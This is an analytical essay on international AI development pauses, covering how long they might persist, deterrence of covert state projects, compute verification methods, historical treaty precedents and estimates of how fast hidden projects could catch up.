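Advanced AI could make a very long pause easier to enforce. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or the regimes' own supporters rebelled. AI officials need not age, and reliable ones would not rebel. The institution could store copies of them in many places and restart an original copy to check whether later ones had changed their aims. If most of the world's military and economic powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, perhaps nobody on Earth could remove it.

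*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It also assumes that AGI already exists, whereas the enforcers of a successful pause on AGI wouldn't have AGI to use, although the paper allows that somewhat weaker AI might be enough. The risk of restraint lasting too long seems greatest for plans that permit human-level AI but stop before superintelligence. For example, once the governments in *AI 2040* have handed the deal over to AIs, humans could shorten the delay only if the AIs' instructions allowed it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes.

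Barnett also considers a pause that never ends, in which, over centuries, people come to see technological stagnation as natural. He doesn't find this particularly plausible.

### Hard to end and hard to maintain

Barnett therefore believes both that a pause would tend to persist and that it would be hard to maintain. These beliefs are consistent if the first is about governments choosing to lift a pause and the second is about somebody breaking it. The difficulty of proving safety and the fear of a sudden jump make governments less willing to lift a pause as time passes, while cheaper computing makes it easier to break.

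In the table's example, the yearly chance that governments lift the pause starts at 20% and halves every five years, while the yearly chance that somebody breaks it starts at 1% and doubles every ten years.

| Time since the pause began | Yearly chance of lifting | Yearly chance of breaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 10 years | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 20 years | 1.3% | 4% | 5.3% |
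| 30 years | 0.3% | 8% | 8.3% |
| 50 years | 0.02% | 32% | 32% |

About 71% of such pauses would end within ten years, mostly because governments lifted them. Of the rest, about half would last beyond year 22, only 1% would reach year 50, and three-quarters would end because somebody broke them. A pause could therefore last longer than is useful and still end in collapse.

According to AI Impacts, Barnett thinks ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years but not for 1,000. The group doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either. Any institution has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping, and one that relies on force may be worse at this.

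The fit is weaker in the first decade or two. Another reader pointed out that if AI development moved to countries with lax rules, governments would feel pressure to end the pause to compete. Whether a pause lasts therefore depends partly on enforcement from the start. Barnett replied that he considered an indefinite pause somewhat plausible but not very likely, which is consistent with the lower part of his range. The upper part requires much more confidence that governments could stop development everywhere for over a decade.

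Carlsmith thinks a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a serious mistake and that enforcing it would plausibly be dangerous, but he doubts that anyone could sustain it. If he is right, a pause is much more likely to last a few decades too long than to last forever.

### Building in an ending

Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, transparency and oversight by several independent bodies to keep the institutions behind a pause from becoming entrenched or abusing their power. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless governments renew it, so supporters of the pause have to win each new vote, but they may keep winning. The US Congress put an expiry date on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then repeatedly renewed them until they lapsed in 2020.

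Sunset clauses could also make a pause between rivals less stable. Each government would know when the other might become free to race and could secretly prepare for that day. Cooperation in games of known length tends to fail near the end for a similar reason. Governments could reduce this risk by negotiating each renewal years in advance, though that would make it easier to extend a pause out of habit.

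Dividing oversight makes it harder for one government or agency to abuse its power, but its effect on the length of a pause depends on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies judge independently, and each would approve a safe system 70% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If all three must agree, they approve the safe system only 34% of the time and the dangerous one 0.1% of the time. If two votes are enough, the figures are 78% and 2.8%. Governments that feared a catastrophe would probably insist on unanimity, and safe systems would then usually be rejected at first.

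## Whether anyone would defect, and whether they would be caught

A government may lose patience when reviewers keep rejecting AI systems that it believes are safe. It could keep building in secret while claiming to comply, or announce that it is leaving the agreement. A country that never joined can build without doing either.

Inspection matters most against a secret violator, whose plan depends on staying hidden. It does little to stop a government that leaves openly. The danger in that case depends on how quickly the government could start building and how the others would respond. A country outside the agreement need not admit inspectors, so the members would have to keep AI chips away from it, persuade it to join or threaten it.

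### How likely discovery must be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to start a secret project. Let G be what it would gain on average if nobody stopped it, P what it would lose if caught, and q the chance that others catch it in time. The project is then worth (1 − q)G − qP, which is less than nothing if

q > G/(G + P)

If the gain from defecting equals the penalty, any chance of getting caught above 50% will deter a government. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must exceed 90%.

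A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence is easier to deter, because it expects to gain less from defecting. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth nine times the penalty for getting caught, and losing control would be as bad as keeping it would be good. A government that sees no danger of losing control is deterred only if its chance of getting caught is at least 90%. If it sees a 40% chance of losing control, its expected gain falls to 1.8 times the penalty, and about a 64% chance of getting caught is enough. At a 50% chance of losing control, the expected gain is zero and no deterrent is needed.

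The longer a secret project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, they have a 76% chance of finding it within four years and a 90% chance within about six and a half. A project that takes only one year faces a 30% chance of discovery.

Discovery must also come early enough to leave time to act. Analysts have to confirm what they have found, and leaders have to agree on a response and carry it out. If that takes a year, a four-year project must be discovered in its first three years, and the chance of stopping it falls to 66%. An 18-month project must be discovered in its first six months, and the chance of stopping it is 16%.

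Even these figures may be too hopeful, because they are calculated as if every project were equally hard to find. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 55% yearly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 30%. But after four years inspectors have found only 57% of the projects, because most of those left are the careful ones. A government that knows it can hide a project well is also more likely to start one.

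History gives no reliable figure for the yearly chance that a defector would be caught. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the discovery rate for covert nuclear weapons programmes between 1991 and 2024 at 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. Nobody knows how many programmes stayed hidden, so this rate doesn't give the chance of catching any particular one.

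### What inspectors could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the networks between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The table also includes ways of finding chips and data centres.

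| Method | What inspectors would observe | Readiness | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Available now, without the other state's consent | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | Heavy, steady demand | Needs help from local utilities | At small scale, many businesses look similar |
| Chip tracking | The path of each new chip from factory to data centre | Feasible now, because few factories make them | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
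| Security features in chips | A log of what each chip computes | Needs years of work and perhaps new chips | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs secure devices that both sides trust | Owners may try to disguise the work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical traces of the work | Could fit existing sites, but needs testing | Other work can resemble training |
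| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Ready now | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Messages, payments and recruitment | In use now | Hard to share as proof |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. Several imperfect layers can still be strong together. If six independent layers each caught 30% of violations, together they would catch 88%. Real layers would catch less than that because their failures would overlap, since a state that can silence its staff can probably also tamper with its equipment.

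### Hidden data centres and missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before other kinds of enforcement, such as tracking new chips and watching known ones. As dangerous AI takes less computing power to build, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites.

A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four below it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

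Analysts can also use satellite images to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official claims about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and reports that they did not always match.

Sales records narrow the search further. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out that a careful state could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

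New chips are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory the processors need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would make many visits unnecessary, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

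Peter Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand. They might also refuse to open military data centres to inspection even if they had nothing to hide, and their rivals couldn't tell whether they did. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.)

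### Training on known chips

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or only running existing ones. Chips that train a large model together alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Power use doesn't follow this regular pattern when chips are answering users' requests.

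In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect training from the rhythm of a datacentre's power use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87% of such runs.

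In small experiments, the best disguise also raised the computing power needed to train a model equally well by 93% to 267%. On the same chips, a three-month run might therefore take six to eleven months, giving inspectors longer to notice it. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real large data centre, and other work with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

False alarms could increase suspicion between the rivals even if everyone complied. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used for the day-long test, inspectors watching 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day, so they would need a quick, routine way to investigate to keep suspicion from growing.

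Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Engineers could limit how much data flows in and out of a group of chips, so that the group could serve users but could hardly join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. As a last resort, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power, but they would lose everything useful the chips do.

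These methods work best while nobody has trained a dangerous model. Peter Barnett points out that once one exists, no government can yet prove it has deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch every group of chips large enough to run the model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Training could also spread across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that progress toward this could, within a decade, make large runs much harder to detect.

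### Research on a handful of chips

Research is harder to verify, since much of it leaves almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

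He lists 28 ways to monitor or control research, and rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best hope of exposing secret projects. Governments could copy an American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud with 10–30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

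Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Auditors could work inside them full time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software could search the companies' code for forbidden experiments. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could then still test an idea on a few hidden chips, but could not try it at scale in a monitored data centre.

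Some of these powers might never be used. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The same power would add little to an AI agreement if governments were too worried about harming diplomatic relations to use it.

Scher thinks a legal ban alone might cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. Most researchers would obey the law, and investors would leave. But a secret state project would not need investors, and its staff would be obeying orders. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the project might hardly need staff either, so interviews and whistleblowers would be much less useful for detecting it.

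### MIRI's reply on covert projects

In a MIRI post of November 2025, the team that drafted the agreement described earlier responded to the objection that countries would cheat. The post's author expects inspectors to find the great majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, though he says nobody knows. He expects that number to fall as hidden chips wear out and inspectors keep looking.

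The low end of this guess is about the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. The high end would be a large secret project, unless the chips were scattered among many owners. Even 10,000 chips in one place could exceed the draft's limit on a single training run within days.

The MIRI post's case for policing research relies on a small number of people driving most of the progress. The post guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people. But a third of the present rate is still fast, and the post admits that the team has not settled how to define forbidden research or check for it.

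His main argument builds on the earlier one, that leaders who feared extinction would want a treaty. He says these leaders would also spend billions on better inspection and threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they could not check, which he calls "verification at gunpoint". In the terms used above, q and P would both be very high.

Leaders who fear advanced AI enough to accept inspection would have little reason to cheat. Inspection has to deter governments that signed under pressure, or whose new leaders think the danger is exaggerated, but those governments are also the most likely to obstruct inspectors. Frightened governments might force inspection on a weak country that doubts the danger, but they could hardly force it on the United States or China.

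The post also considers the objection that nobody would know what a hidden project had achieved. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they thought a violator had, and see how far it got. The author has mixed feelings about this, because it would show how urgent the threat was but could also lead the authorities to build what they were trying to prevent.

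One commenter asked how the agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have money and an interest in unusual weapons, and governments have failed to defeat them. The commenter expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use and to make some researchers willing to change sides. The author called this a good case to study and replied that owners could still use monitored chips to run existing models, so a ban would not leave large numbers of chips unwanted. He added that members would fight chip smuggling as they fight the spread of nuclear materials.

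That answer is more convincing for a cartel than for a state, because a cartel would have to recruit rare experts and power thousands of chips without anybody informing on it. A government can order people to work, guard the site and call it a military base.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union did roughly this with biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

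By then the Soviet government was expanding its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps 60,000. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

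Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992. This huge programme had run for about 14 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before Pasechnik exposed it. If the chance of full exposure had been 30% a year, the programme would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. At 5% a year, it would have had about a 50% chance.

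Exposure brought little punishment. The American and British governments pressed Soviet leaders mostly in private, because they did not want to damage relations as the Cold War was ending. Both q and P were low. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, so the programme also shows that a promise does little to reassure a rival who can't check it.

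An AI agreement with inspectors would be much harder to cheat on than the Biological Weapons Convention. A large data centre is easier to recognise than a germ laboratory, which can look just like a vaccine plant. Small-scale AI research is more like biological weapons work, because it needs little space and has many innocent uses. Late detection might also have much worse consequences for AI. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage in 14 years of cheating, whereas a secret superintelligence project might gain one in only a few years.

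### Countries that never join

MIRI accepts in another post that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's caution. It proposes denying outsiders advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all belonged, they would control nearly every step in making them, and an outsider's existing stock would gradually wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work for banned projects abroad.

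Countries that joined would get access to the members' computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

The post compares the situation to nuclear weapons, where the record is mixed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite severe sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty while other countries repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. Sanctions and sabotage can delay a determined government, but delay is enough only if the members use the time that gives them.

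Chip denial should work for some years against a small, poor country, but it works less well against a group of middle-sized ones. Peter Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that the United States and China may not always be able to get other states to cooperate. MIRI also concedes that members who doubted they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement and join the race, so one holdout could end a pause that every member wanted to keep.

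### Open withdrawal and the end of New START

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the best evidence that distrustful rivals can accept close inspection. START I, signed in 1991, let each side count the other's missiles and bombers on site. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, down from roughly 10,000 around 1990. It also allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300.

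The New START system of nuclear limits and inspections between the United States and Russia ended openly, not through secret cheating. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation while promising to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The treaty and its limits expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place, almost six years after inspections stopped.

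An AI agreement could also fail after a quarrel about something else, but the failure could be more dangerous. When New START expired, each side could already destroy the other, so a few hundred extra warheads would have changed little. A government leaving an AI agreement might expect a lead of a few months to be decisive. Unlike warheads, chips also earn money in peacetime, so companies would press their governments to lift the limits.

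Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that arms control is a good model for AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them. He writes that a nuclear programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while the ingredients of AI are spread throughout the world economy. He is right about algorithms and talent, but advanced chips are a partial exception for now.

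Withdrawal terms can delay a government that wants to leave an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a departing government would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of chips, and the other members could act against it afterwards if it raced to build advanced AI. One reader doubted that any great power would sign this, noting that the Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. One of the drafters replied that he had little confidence in the specific terms.

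Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give only four months' notice before withdrawing. If an outside country starts catching up, he wants members to be free to respond before it can build a data centre, which has taken as little as four months. About 70% of the 86 international agreements he cites for comparison require longer notice. A short notice period makes governments more willing to join, but gives the other members less time to prepare when one leaves for worse reasons.

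### When governments change

Leaving international bodies is fairly common. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits since 1914 in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* and describe them as often strategic, disadvantageous to the country leaving, and temporary. Their brief for the United Nations University adds that states often return when the organisation changes, when politics at home shifts or when the drawbacks of leaving become clear. An AI agreement might not last long enough for a state to return. A government that came back after four years of racing to build more advanced AI would still have the models and methods it had developed.

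*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 dissertation by Bang-Jensen, identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left security treaties less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, which is encouraging. But they were more likely to leave treaties that had precise rules or gave power to an outside body. An AI agreement would need both precise limits on computing power and an outside inspectorate to check them. Procedures for settling disputes may lower the risk of withdrawal.

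Some of these exits were what Bang-Jensen calls pragmatic, meaning the state left because it faced consequences under the treaty for violating it. This supports the earlier worry that better inspection could lead some secret violators to leave openly, though the other members would then at least know what was happening.

Leaving an agreement seems to do little diplomatic damage compared with what a state might gain. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) studied how withdrawal affects later cooperation, using treaties registered with the United Nations and France's exit from a NATO agreement on stationing troops. In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. That would hardly deter a government that hoped to lead the world in superintelligence, so members would need to impose a much heavier penalty.

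A new leader can quickly change whether a state stays in an agreement. New START was about two weeks from expiring when Joe Biden became president in January 2021, and he agreed to the five-year extension that the previous administration had not. Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 also followed a change of president. But when a new leader has different supporters from the last one, democracies change their alliances, United Nations votes and sanctions less than other states do. Both kinds of state tend to change their trade policy.

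Treaties can also fail before they take effect. A leader is less likely to ratify a treaty that a predecessor negotiated if the two draw support from different groups. If governments phased in an AI agreement over several years, as the MIRI team proposes, new leaders would have several chances to refuse the next stage.

Over a long pause, even a small chance that each new government will withdraw adds up to a substantial risk. Twenty years would include five American presidential elections. If each winner had a 10% chance of withdrawing, the United States would have only a 59% chance of staying in for the whole period, however good the inspectors were.

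## How fast capability spreads past the restraint

An agreement can weaken even while every member keeps to it, because the AI it restricts gets easier for everyone else to build. This spread, called diffusion, comes partly from better methods and cheaper chips. A project can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Or it can skip most of the work by downloading a released model, stealing one, or training its own model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

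### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leading developers stop where they are, and a hidden project has a fraction f of the computing power they used to get there. Let h be the time in which better methods halve the computing power that this capability requires. After a time t, the requirement has fallen to 2^(−t/h) of its original level. The project catches up when that equals f, so

t = h × log₂(1/f)

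where log₂(1/f) is the number of halvings between the leaders' computing power and the project's. A project with an eighth of the leaders' computing power has to wait for three halvings. One with a tenth has to wait for about 3.3, and one with a hundredth for about 6.6.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leaders' computing power would catch up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. The estimate's 95% range runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts the 10% case between 17 and 47 months.

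Inspectors gain less time from finding hidden chips than they might expect, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in chips. If they find 90% of a secret project's chips, they delay it by about 27 months, and finding 90% of the rest adds another 27 months. A project that doubles its stock of chips through smuggling saves 8 months.

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait if the project can still buy chips. If a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, the gap closes as fast as it would with an h of 6 months, and the 10% project catches up in 20 months instead of 27. An agreement that tracks every new chip would remove most of this effect.

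Building superintelligence can take a hidden project longer than catching up with a paused leader. If superintelligence would take M times the leaders' computing power with today's methods, the hidden project needs h × log₂(M/f) months to build it. With M at 100, the 10% project needs about 80 months. If the leaders stop just short of superintelligence, M is close to one and the project needs only the 27 months it takes to catch up. Pausing early therefore leaves more time before a hidden project can do serious harm. *AI 2040* gives up much of this time by letting companies reach the level of the best human experts before it holds them there.

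### Newer and faster estimates

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate covers all stages of training, while the 2024 study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, gives even higher figures.

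| Estimate | Fall in computing power needed, per year | h | Catch-up with 10% | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho, 2026, low end | 2× | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Ho, 2026, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ho, 2026, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
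| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

If Ho's best guess is right, a hidden project would catch up more than twice as fast as Carlsmith's figures suggest. The evidence is weak, partly because the estimates depend on how much computing power each model took, which companies rarely publish. Scher's method also draws a line through the models that used the least computing power to reach each level of capability, so a few odd cases can distort it. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that pace held for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. Scher prefers the median for this reason, but he says in the discussion of the post that he also expects the missing data on closed models to make the estimates too low.

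*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these estimates and uses threefold a year for its own calculations. Cunningham and colleagues consider the figures since 2024 especially uncertain.

Falling prices are an unreliable measure of this kind of progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the formula would have the 10% project catch up in 11 months. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and because companies accept smaller profits to compete. The price of an answer also reflects the cost of running a model, not training it, and a small, cheap model may be capable because somebody first trained a large, expensive one.

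*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes by looking only at models that anyone can download, where competition leaves little room for profit, and by adjusting for falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). This figure is still an estimate of how efficiently models run, so it matters most to a project that already has a model and wants to run many copies.

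### Whether methods would keep improving

The catch-up times all assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate after governments limited computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study had found that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, they could explain less than a tenfold gain.

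They then trained models at a range of sizes using the LSTM design and the Transformer, which replaced it and is behind current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the large training runs of 2023. They attribute 88% of the gain they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as models grow. For very small runs, the whole gain over the period may have been only about twentyfold. Progress that looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have come largely from applying a few ideas in ever larger runs.

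A limit on computing power would stop that part of the progress. If it stopped half, every catch-up time in the table would double. If it stopped 88%, the 10% project would need about 100 months instead of 12, using Ho's best guess. That estimate is probably too hopeful, since a new design can bring a sudden gain even if nobody's computing power grows. But Gundlach and colleagues add that limits would also make such designs harder to find, because some look unimpressive until somebody tries them at scale.

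Epoch AI finds this partly convincing. Its main objection is that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions concern runs a hundred thousand times larger. The experiments also did not test better training data or the later stages of training, which may explain much of the recent progress. Models improved over the year before Ho wrote even though training runs had not grown much. A hidden project could keep improving its data under a limit. Cunningham and colleagues also note that better methods have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Little progress should have been possible at that scale if progress depended entirely on size.

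Progress could also slow if research effort stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, has roughly tripled every year. If efficiency also tripled every year, then each doubling of all the research ever done doubles efficiency. We can use this to estimate how fast efficiency would grow if effort stayed constant from the day a limit began.

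| Progress before the limit | Project's computing power | Catch-up if research keeps growing | Catch-up if research stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 10% | 2.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 3× a year | 1% | 4.2 years | 90 years |
| 10× a year | 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 10× a year | 1% | 2 years | 7.3 years |

A figure of 90 years isn't reliable, but the table shows how much the times depend on research effort. If a ban cut effort to a tenth, as Scher thinks a law alone might do, the times in the last column would be ten times longer.

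AI systems could supply the missing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more human staff or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. At 9%, progress under a limit would gradually slow down. Above 15%, it would speed up, and even a small hidden project might soon catch up. Carlsmith also expects a pause to slow the improvement of methods but warns that automated research could counteract this.

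### Copying the leaders

A project can catch up with an open-weight model at once by downloading it, however little computing power the project has for training. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

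Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI put the average at four months between January and May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). Open models tend to look better on public tests, which developers can prepare for. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

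These lags are much shorter than the catch-up times in the first table because the followers aren't hiding. They buy more chips every year and learn from what the leaders publish. The leaders' training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and better methods add another three- to tenfold. At that combined rate, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and equally good methods should be seven to eleven months behind. The actual gap is usually smaller, so the followers probably either gain something from copying or have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power for the training runs that matter.

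Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help a company catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it can cut the computing power a company needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. In the formula, a threefold saving makes a project with 10% of the leaders' computing power equivalent to one with 30%, so it would catch up in 14 months instead of 27. But the company needs access to the stronger model, and distillation mainly helps it approach that model's level, not pass it. Leaders can slow followers down by keeping their best models to themselves.

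The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results. It also quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who credits a small, talented team but adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz sees clear signs of distillation from Claude and thinks the model's large size explains many of its gains. His median guess was that it was six months behind.

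A stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 accelerators, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, most people who had downloaded the model could not legally run it at full size, though they could run smaller models.

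If the developers of open models kept going, the lag would also be roughly the longest the leaders could pause without losing their lead. Amodei makes this point about China, as Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026). Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that in practice they just want a larger one. A pause that included the Chinese developers would remove this problem, but nobody could withdraw the models those developers had already released.

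### Limits that must keep falling

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on training runs, so Carlsmith suggests rules that tighten over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, would have to fall by about 65% a year to keep holding back the same capability.

After five years, the limit would be about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in ten days. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about seven hours. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few hundred data centres and end up monitoring individual chips. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

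Governments couldn't safely fix the schedule in advance either. The limit would need to fall about 20-fold in five years if h is 14 months, and about 4,000-fold if h is 5 months. Governments would have to estimate progress as they went and agree on each reduction, but the country with the better methods would have a reason to understate how good they were.

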